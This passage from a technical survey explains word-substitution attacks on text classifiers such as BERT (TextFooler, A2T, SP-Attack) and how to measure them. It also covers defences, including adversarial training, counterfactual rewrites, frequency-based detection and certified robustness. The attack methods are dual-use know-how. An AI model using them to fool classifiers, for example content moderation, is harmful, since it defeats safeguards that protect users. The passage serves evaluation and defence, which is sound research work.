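| TextFooler | Morris and colleagues | 0.5 | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| A2T | Yoo and Qi | 0.8 | 42.9% | 20.9% |
| TFAdjusted | Morris and colleagues | 0.9 | 13.9% | 10.6% |

The success rates depend on how strict the constraints are. These strict limits probably also reject some valid attacks, because a text can keep its label while losing part of its meaning. In one example, TextFooler turned "a passable date film" into "a presentable date film", which flipped the prediction from negative to positive, and TFAdjusted found no acceptable alternative. A sentence-similarity threshold applies only to the encoder that the researchers calibrated it on, so the TOKI study's scores should not be judged against 0.98.

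The word-similarity limit affects an attack's success rate most. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit from TFAdjusted, its success rate rose from 13.9% to 87.1% on IMDB and from 10.6% to 52.9% on Rotten Tomatoes. Removing only the sentence-similarity limit raised the rates to 45.0% and 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker added about one point. If the TOKI-guided attack ran without A2T's word-similarity limit, that alone could have produced a gain larger than its 8-point average.

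Differences in constraints can reverse a ranking. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than an older attack that searches with a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints on Rotten Tomatoes, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries. With TextFooler's constraints, it succeeded on 95.0% of texts, against 91.1% for TextFooler's search. With the strict constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by about 80 points, compared with 1 to 4 points for changing the search method.

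Human ratings in *Elephant in the Room* (2020) suggest the same trade-off. Altered texts generally became less readable as attacks succeeded more often, although TextFooler's texts stayed fluent. An auditor should therefore compare attacks under the same constraints and query budgets, and plot their success rates over a range of similarity thresholds, as Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues did. TextFooler's search with A2T's limits would be a strong baseline for the TOKI-guided attack.

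### Counting changes on the same texts

An attack that fails more often can look better when attacks are compared by the average number of words they change. In this made-up example, two attacks try to flip a classifier's labels on the same five reviews.

| Review | Changes needed by attack A | Changes needed by attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | failed | 6 |
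| 5 | failed | 8 |
| Average over own successes | 3 | 4 |
| Average over reviews 1 to 3 | 3 | 2 |

Attack B needs one word fewer on every review that both attacks can flip, but the two hard reviews that only B flips raise its average word count. Averaging only over the reviews that both flip corrects this, but leaves out B's two extra successes.

A better summary is the share of all N attempted texts that an attack flips with at most k changes:

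S(k) = (number of texts flipped with k changes or fewer) / N.

With at most two changes, A flips 20% of the reviews and B flips 40%. With at most four, both flip 60%. With at most eight, A still flips 60% and B flips 100%. Failures stay in the denominator, so skipping hard texts can't improve an attack's result. For texts of very different lengths, the limit k should be a percentage of the words.

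Running both attacks on the same texts also makes the significance test simple. If b texts fall only to the first attack and c fall only to the second, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The TOKI-guided attack beat A2T by about two texts on the newsgroup posts. Even in the most favourable case, where b is 2 and c is 0, z is only 1.4, below the usual significance threshold of 2.

### Correlated words or just rare ones?

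Even a valid, well-measured attack may succeed for a different reason than the auditor suspects. A replacement word may fool a classifier because it is correlated with another class, or because it was too rare in the training data for the classifier to learn anything useful about it. "Insipid" could have worked for the second reason. Replacing "banal" with it removed a familiar sign of a negative review, and "insipid" itself may have had little effect on the prediction.

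*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that attacks consistently replaced words with ones that were rarer in the training data. This held across attacks and datasets, even when words that never appeared in the training data were excluded. Most of the differences were large relative to the spread of the frequencies.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, extended the comparison to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. They define the frequency of a text x with L words as the average training count φ of its n-grams g:

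Φₙ(x) = (1 / (L − n + 1)) Σ φ(gᵢ).

They tested six attack methods against three types of network on film reviews and news. The average frequency of single words fell in 91.3% of the successful attacks, and that of word pairs fell in 93.5%. Checking word pairs can catch substitutions that checking single words misses. In one example, "stunning" replaced "impressed" in "will be impressed by". "Stunning" occurred 22 times in the training data and "impressed" only 6, but neither "be stunning" nor "stunning by" occurred at all.

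These percentages overstate the evidence for rarity, because almost any edit to a natural sentence breaks up familiar word pairs, whether or not it fools the classifier. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem with a more direct test, which compared random substitutions in IMDB reviews that raised n-gram frequency with ones that lowered it. A convolutional network performed about as well on the texts with raised frequency as on the originals, but worse on those with lowered frequency. Since the substituted words were not chosen for their link to a class, rarity can hurt performance even without such a link.

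In the TOKI-guided attack, a word's rarity is hard to separate from its correlation with a class. A keyword may have a low importance score only because it rarely appeared in the classifier's training data, and a rare non-keyword may have a high score by chance. Tung and colleagues did not use random or frequency-matched words as a control.

An auditor can separate the two causes by replacing the same word in the same texts with several kinds of substitute. In an invented example, the suspected word is "arrived", which replaces "came" in positive reviews, and the training set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

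| Replacement for "came" | Training reviews with the word | Share negative | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mask | – | – | 2% |
| Common verb, no link | 2,000 | 50% | 4% |
| Rare verb, no link | 40 | 50% | 9% |
| Rare verb, linked to positive | 40 | 25% | 6% |
| "Arrived", linked to negative | 40 | 75% | 20% |

The mask row shows how many predictions flip just because "came" is gone. Using a rare verb instead of a common one adds 5 points, which is the effect of rarity. Using "arrived" instead of an unlinked rare verb adds 11 points, which is the effect of the correlation. If rarity explained everything, the last three rows would be about equal. In practice, each row should average over many words, since any single verb may have quirks.

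The substitutes should match in part of speech, similarity to the original word, and how often they occur next to the neighbouring words. Each row should also use the same number of attempts per text. If a random word has a 5% chance of flipping a prediction, an attack that tries 20 such words independently has a 64% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.95²⁰). Such chance successes are a serious risk because nearly every word in the vocabulary could flip the prediction for some texts in the classifiers that Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues tested.

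Keyword swaps need a different comparison. To find out why swapping in "insipid" worked, the auditor would try other critical words that are equally rare but have higher importance scores. If the prediction stays negative with those words, the low score of "insipid" helps explain why it worked. If they flip the prediction just as often, the classifier probably has trouble with rare critical words in general, and adding training examples of them would help more than removing a spurious link.

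Raters should label the texts that flipped the classifier's prediction in every row, without knowing which substitute produced them. Random words are more likely than class-correlated words to turn a sentence into nonsense, so comparing raw flip rates could make the random-word control look stronger than it is and hide a real effect of correlation.

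## Defending a classifier and checking that the defence works

Tung and colleagues suggest that TOKI's output could help developers improve a model, but they did not retrain a model or test any other defence. We can therefore only infer from their study that a classifier becomes safer when it stops relying on irrelevant words. The evidence on repairs comes from other work.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts most defences into adversarial training, control of altered inputs, and certificates that limit what an attack can do. Most of the research it reviews is on adversarial training. Researchers who work on spurious correlations often measure accuracy on difficult texts instead of attack success, so their repairs are hard to compare with these defences.

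### Balancing and rewriting the training texts

The most direct repair is to remove the correlation between the spurious word and the class from the training data. Suppose the word appears in 200 reviews, 150 of them negative. Deleting 100 of the negative ones leaves 50 in each class, but this discards half the reviews that contain the word and changes the counts of every other word in them. An auditor should balance only spurious words, because balancing all words would also remove valid evidence of the class.

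For each pattern that UNMASK found their models relied on, Ravuru and Srivastava group the training texts by label and by whether the pattern is present. They then take equal numbers from each group and retrain the model's final layer on those texts. On CivilComments, BERT did better on its worst combination of identity group and label after this retraining, but its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

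The same repair did not help on MNLI, where product of experts worked better. This method trains a small model on the spurious patterns alone and combines its output with the main model's, so the main model gains little from learning the patterns again. A weighted version raised BERT's accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs from 52.4% to 65.0%. But on CivilComments it brought accuracy on the worst group to only 64.7%, compared with 71.8% for retraining the final layer. An auditor should therefore expect to try more than one repair.

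Another option is to add counterfactual rewrites, which change the words that determine the label, change the label to match, and leave everything else alone. "The fan works, it is quiet, and it came with a cable" becomes "The fan is broken, it is noisy, and it came with a cable", with the label "negative". If someone adds a rewrite of every review in a balanced collection, the word that appeared in 150 negative and 50 positive reviews will appear in 200 of each, so it will no longer correlate with the label. Valid words such as "works" will still correlate with the label, because the rewrites replace them.

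Ordinary classifiers can do badly on such rewrites. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) tested a logistic regression classifier, which adds up word weights as in the fan example. It correctly labelled 81.6% of original film reviews but only 61.5% of counterfactual ones. On Kindle reviews, its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 51.4%. A penalty on large weights, a standard way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, improved accuracy on the counterfactual texts by at most two percentage points. Many of the spurious words were so strongly correlated with a class that shrinking all the weights together did not remove their influence.

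Language models can now write the new texts. *CoBA* (2025) breaks each text into statements with a subject, relation and object, such as "fan, came with, cable". It changes some of these statements and has a language model write a new text from them. The method is meant to weaken several biases at once, including gender bias.

Rewriting can also create new spurious words, as the annotators' negations did in the fact-checking dataset that Schuster and colleagues studied. A language model that overuses certain phrases could have the same effect, so the auditor should repeat the word counts on the augmented data.

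### Training on synonym attacks

Yoo and Qi designed A2T for adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data with their original labels. They first train the model on the ordinary data for one pass, then for three more passes with attacked texts added. Before each of those passes, they attack the current model until they have new examples equal to 20% of the training set. Training then minimises

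L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, A(x), y),

where A(x) is the attacked version of text x. They set α to 1, which gives both losses equal weight. In a test on IMDB, attacking more than 20% of the data did not make the model more robust.

The table shows how often five attacks succeeded against BERT before and after this training.

| Attack | IMDB, before | IMDB, after | Rotten Tomatoes, before | Rotten Tomatoes, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after |
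|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% | 25.4% | 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 37.8% | 34.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% | 40.3% | 26.4% |

On IMDB, the training helped against every attack. On Rotten Tomatoes, it did little against any attack except A2T and PSO. On Yelp, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often after the training than before. TextFooler accepts replacements that are much less similar to the original words than A2T does, so the model had probably seen few swaps like TextFooler's during training.

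Any extra variety in the data would have produced some of the improvement. When Yoo and Qi instead added reviews machine-translated into German and back, A2T's success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9% to 33.1%, about a third of the drop from adversarial training.

Training a classifier on poor attacks can make it easier to fool and less accurate. When Yoo and Qi trained BERT on the output of A2T-MLM, which often changes a text's meaning, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%, and ordinary accuracy fell on all four datasets they tested. Training with A2T itself slightly raised accuracy on the three review datasets. If an edit changes a text's correct label, keeping the old label teaches the model a mistake, so an auditor should check a sample of the attacked texts before training on them.

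Even good synonym swaps do not directly address spurious words. A model could learn to treat "back" and its near-synonyms alike but still associate all of them with negative reviews. To remove that association, the training data needs positive reviews that contain "back".

### Adding other classes' words while keeping the label

SP-Defense, which Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues designed against one-word attacks, creates such texts. It replaces one word of a training text and keeps the label. It chooses the replacement in one of three ways:

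- It picks a random word from the vocabulary.
- It uses the gradient to estimate which substitution would most reduce the probability of the correct label.
- It picks a word that is much more frequent in another class and puts it at a random position.

For a text with label y, the third method draws from the set

T(y) = { t : max log freq(t, y′) − log freq(t, y) > 1 },

where the maximum is over all other labels y′. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1 means that the word is about 2.7 times as frequent in the other class. The word with 150 negative and 50 positive reviews has a difference of ln 3 = 1.10, so SP-Defense could place it in positive reviews. A word with 2,200 negative and 1,800 positive reviews has a difference of 0.20 and does not qualify.

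The rule has no minimum count, so it can pick up rare words whose link to a class is due to chance. It also treats valid and spurious words alike, so it can select "awful" as easily as "cable". If "awful" replaces "brilliant" in a short positive review, the review's original label may no longer be correct. An auditor could limit the set to spurious words, but Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues did not test this.

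In each training batch, half the texts get the gradient-based substitution. Each text in the other half is, at random, left unchanged, given a random substitution or given words from T(y). The table shows SP-Attack's success rates against models trained in different ways.

| Model and dataset | No defence | Random substitutions | A2T training | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG (news topics) | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
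| BERT, MR (film reviews) | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| BERT, SST2 (film reviews) | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| BERT, HATE (hate speech) | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |
| DistilBERT, AG | 89.9% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| DistilBERT, MR | 73.2% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 85.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
| DistilBERT, HATE | 94.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 68.4% |

SP-Defense gave the lowest attack success rate of the three kinds of training in every row, and ordinary accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. But SP-Attack still succeeded on more than 60% of texts in six of the eight cases. On MR, SP-Defense did not lower the success rate against DistilBERT, and the other two kinds of training raised it. The undefended model's rate of 73.2% is unusually low, so that model may have been atypical.

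The robustness measure ρ is the share of text–word pairs for which no single replacement flips the prediction. It improved far more on the training texts than on new ones. For BERT on MR, SP-Defense raised ρ from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts, removing nearly all the flips that the search could find. On test texts, ρ rose only from 77.2% to 83.1%, removing about a quarter of them. The model had probably memorised the labels of the training texts, which it had seen in many altered forms. Measuring ρ only on training data would therefore overstate how well the defence works on new texts.

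*KATG* (Shen, Li and Chen, 2022) targets irrelevant words more directly. It looks for nouns that contribute little to a prediction but appear much more often in another class. A neural network then writes a new sentence in the style of one text, borrowing from texts of the other class that contain these nouns. In the paper's example, negative product reviews often mention "Blackberry" and "Iphone4s", so the network adds both words to a positive review and keeps the positive label. The method discards any new sentence that a classifier does not assign to the intended class. This protects the labels but may also remove the most useful examples, the ones that would have fooled the classifier.

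Shen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on film reviews and tested it on sentences from attacks it had not trained on. Its average accuracy was 84.5% when the training sentences came from KATG, and 66.7% to 77.1% when they came from four other methods. These averages cover different test sets, because each excludes the method's own sentences. KATG's sentences were the hardest to classify, and only KATG's average excludes them. On the three test sets that KATG shares with its closest rival, it leads by less than four points, 85.1% to 81.5%.

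The choice of irrelevant words affected both robust and ordinary accuracy, which fell by 6.8 and 1.8 points when Shen and colleagues picked the source texts at random. They tested only on stored sentences from attacks on the undefended model, so the results do not show how well KATG would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

### Penalising reliance on listed words

A developer can also leave the training texts alone and penalise the model when certain words influence its predictions. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022) does this with the loss

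L = L′ + λ Σ φ(t)².

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, φ(t) is the importance score of word t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over a list of suspected spurious words. If "cable" has a score of −0.3, it adds 0.09 to the sum, but at −0.1 it adds only 0.01. The method makes a new list after each pass through the data, so it can respond when the model starts relying on a different spurious word. The study also tried masking the listed words, which is simpler but can remove useful information.

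TOKI's non-keywords could serve as the list, although Tung and colleagues did not try this. Training pushes the importance score towards zero, but if the explanation method is unfaithful, the score can fall while the word still affects predictions. The auditor should therefore check the repaired model by inserting and removing the words rather than by reusing the penalty's explanation method.

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, work on the classifier's embeddings instead. They found that spurious correlations make unrelated words cluster together. For example, a sentiment classifier may learn to associate "performances" with positive film reviews. Their training method, NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), adds penalties that prevent such clusters. An auditor can check for this clustering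 by comparing a word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. If the neighbours of "performances" change from words about acting to words of praise, the model has probably learned the spurious correlation.

### Catching attacks on a running classifier

A detector can protect a classifier without retraining it. The method in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, called FGWS, exploits the fact that attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones:

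1. It finds every word in the text that is rarer in the training data than a set threshold.
2. It replaces each of them with the most frequent similar word, if that word is more common.
3. It runs the classifier on both versions and flags the text if the probability of the original prediction falls by more than a limit γ.

In one example, an attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which flipped the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. FGWS changed the two substituted words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the classifier again predicted positive, with 99.9% probability.

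On IMDB reviews classified by RoBERTa, FGWS detected 76% to 92% of successful attacks, depending on the attack method, and falsely flagged 9.3% of untouched reviews. The 92% was for the method the researchers used to tune the frequency threshold. On shorter film reviews, FGWS detected 57% to 75% of successful attacks and falsely flagged 11.4% of untouched reviews.

The best F1 score, 91.4%, comes from a test in which half the texts were attacked. In real use, attacks may be much rarer. If 100 of 10,000 reviews were attacked, a detector that catches 76% of them and falsely flags 9.3% of the rest would raise 76 correct alarms and about 921 false ones, so only about one alarm in 13 would be correct.

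FGWS might catch a swap like "insipid" for "banal", but it is poorly suited to attacks using common class-correlated words. It does not change frequent words such as "back" and "through", and would probably not change the common contract words that disguised unfair clauses. The researchers left open whether it works when the new words are as frequent as the old ones. In preliminary tests, attacks restricted to equally frequent words succeeded much less often because they had fewer candidates, but this finding applies to synonym swaps, not to inserted words.

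*RTD-Guard* (2026) uses replaced-token detection, in which a language model predicts which words in a text were replaced. It needs only black-box access to the classifier. Such a detector could flag a common word in an odd place, but a class-correlated word that fits its context would be harder to detect.

Tung and colleagues propose running TOKI itself as a monitor. TOKI is slow and misses some untrustworthy predictions. They also tested it only on correct predictions, whereas a successful attack produces a wrong one. If inserted words such as "back" and "through" cause a wrong "negative" label, TOKI could flag the prediction because those words are unrelated to the class. A keyword swap would be harder to catch. If it weakens the praise in a review until "awfully" decides the label, TOKI may accept the prediction because the explanation contains a plausible negative word.

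### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no combination of listed changes can alter a prediction. Suppose that a repaired version of the linear fan classifier has these weights, with zero for all other words in the review:

| Word in the review | Weight | Allowed substitutes | Lowest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | +0.8 | runs (+0.7), functions (+0.6) | +0.6 |
| quiet | +0.5 | silent (+0.4) | +0.4 |
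| cable | −0.6 | cord (−0.7) | −0.7 |

The original score is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.6 = +0.7. In the worst case it is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.7 = +0.3, which is still positive, so this one sum proves that all 12 versions of the review (3 × 2 × 2) keep the label "positive".

The proof covers only those 12 versions. If an attacker adds "and a warranty", and "warranty" has a weight of −0.8, the score falls to −0.1 and the prediction becomes negative. An unlisted substitute can do the same. If "operates" has a weight of −0.1, replacing "works" with it gives a score of −0.2. The classifier also still treats "cable" as strong evidence of a complaint, so a certificate for synonyms does not show that a prediction is trustworthy.

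Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, extended this idea to neural networks. Exhaustive testing was impossible, because the median IMDB review had about 10³¹ allowed versions. They used interval bound propagation, which records the lowest and highest value that each number in a word's embedding can take across the allowed substitutes:

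lowerⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ, and upperⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all allowed words w.

Interval bound propagation calculates the range of possible values in each layer from the ranges in the previous one. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case those ranges allow, the prediction is certified.

These ranges also include combinations that match no real word. Suppose two allowed words have embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the score is 1.5 minus the sum of the embedding's two numbers. Both words give a score of +0.5. But the ranges allow (1, 1), which gives −0.5, so the method cannot certify the prediction even though no allowed word changes it.

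Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by adding the worst-case loss to the training objective, so that the network learned to keep its ranges narrow. They allowed up to eight substitutes per word, all near neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. Accuracy on IMDB under attack was 75%, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on extra altered texts. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) used the same technique and also tested allowed substitutions exhaustively, which exposed weaknesses that adversarial training had left.

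Certificates are harder to obtain for transformers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. SAFER, an alternative that adds random word substitutions, lowered ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%. The study's method, CISS, reached a certified accuracy of 76.5% on IMDB and 90.6% on Yelp reviews.

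Recent claims of certified robustness need careful reading. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train LSTMs and convolutional networks to respond smoothly to changes in their inputs. For a change δ in the embeddings, they prove that each output F satisfies

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

Mⱼ is an upper limit on how steeply the output can change with input j, and Tⱼₖ is a limit on how quickly that slope can change. Training penalises both. Adding the second sum loosens the guarantee, although the paper claims it tightens it. Mⱼ already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and the second only adds a positive term. The extra penalty may still help in practice by making the network smoother.

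The paper reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo questions. This is the network's accuracy under one attack, PSO, not the share of predictions proven robust, and it counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 72.6% for a normally trained network, so it labels about 0.633 × 0.907 = 57% of all texts correctly under the attack.

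The claimed lead of 23.4 points over GBM, an earlier method that limits only the slopes, is also uncertain. Bouri and colleagues define accuracy under attack in the same way for all methods, and by that definition GBM's 67.3% amounts to 49% of all texts. But the figures for GBM and the other rival methods are all below those methods' ordinary accuracy, as we would expect if the figures already covered all texts. In that case, GBM would be ahead by 67% to 57%. The guarantee covers only substitutions that keep the text the same length, not insertions or deletions.

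### Checking a repaired classifier

An auditor can check any of these repairs with the same procedure, using texts that played no part in the repair:

1. **Rebuild the attack against the repaired model.** The auditor recalculates the gradients, importance scores and word lists, because the old ones describe the old model. Yoo and Qi's results show why. After A2T training, BERT correctly labelled 94% of the stored TextFooler examples that had fooled the original IMDB model. But when TextFooler attacked the retrained model afresh, it succeeded 66% of the time.
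2. **Use attacks that the repair did not train on.** These should include another source of synonyms, one-word replacements and insertions of class-correlated words. The constraints, query limits and human label checks should be the same before and after the repair.
3. **Recheck ordinary accuracy, overall and for each group.** An average can hide a new problem. When Ravuru and Srivastava used product of experts on CivilComments, balancing UNMASK's patterns gave higher accuracy on harmless comments about all eight identity groups than balancing high-PMI words did, but lower accuracy on toxic comments about every one of them. A moderator might not accept that exchange.
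4. **Look for new spurious words.** The auditor repeats the word counts if the training data has changed, then screens the repaired model for words that it associates with the wrong label. Insertion tests should cover words related to the one that the repair targeted, since the model may have moved to a substitute.

Attack success rates usually leave out texts that the model gets wrong without an attack, so a repair can improve the rate while making the model less accurate. A better figure for comparing the two models is the share of all texts that the model labels correctly under attack:

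accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

For BERT on IMDB, A2T training raised this share under TextFooler from 0.940 × 0.150 = 14% to 0.945 × 0.340 = 32%.

In this invented example, a developer has repaired a review classifier that relied on "cable", using counterfactual rewrites.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 92% | 91% |
| Stored attack texts labelled correctly | 0% | 95% |
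| Success rate of a newly built attack | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy under the new attack | 37% | 50% |
| Positive reviews flipped by adding "cable" | 25% | 2% |
| Positive reviews flipped by adding "charger" | 6% | 14% |

The repair fixed the link to "cable" with little loss of accuracy, but testing on the stored texts makes the model look much safer than it is. The classifier now relies more on "charger", perhaps because the rewrites kept "cable" but often dropped mentions of other accessories. The developer should add positive reviews that mention chargers, retrain the model and run all the checks again.
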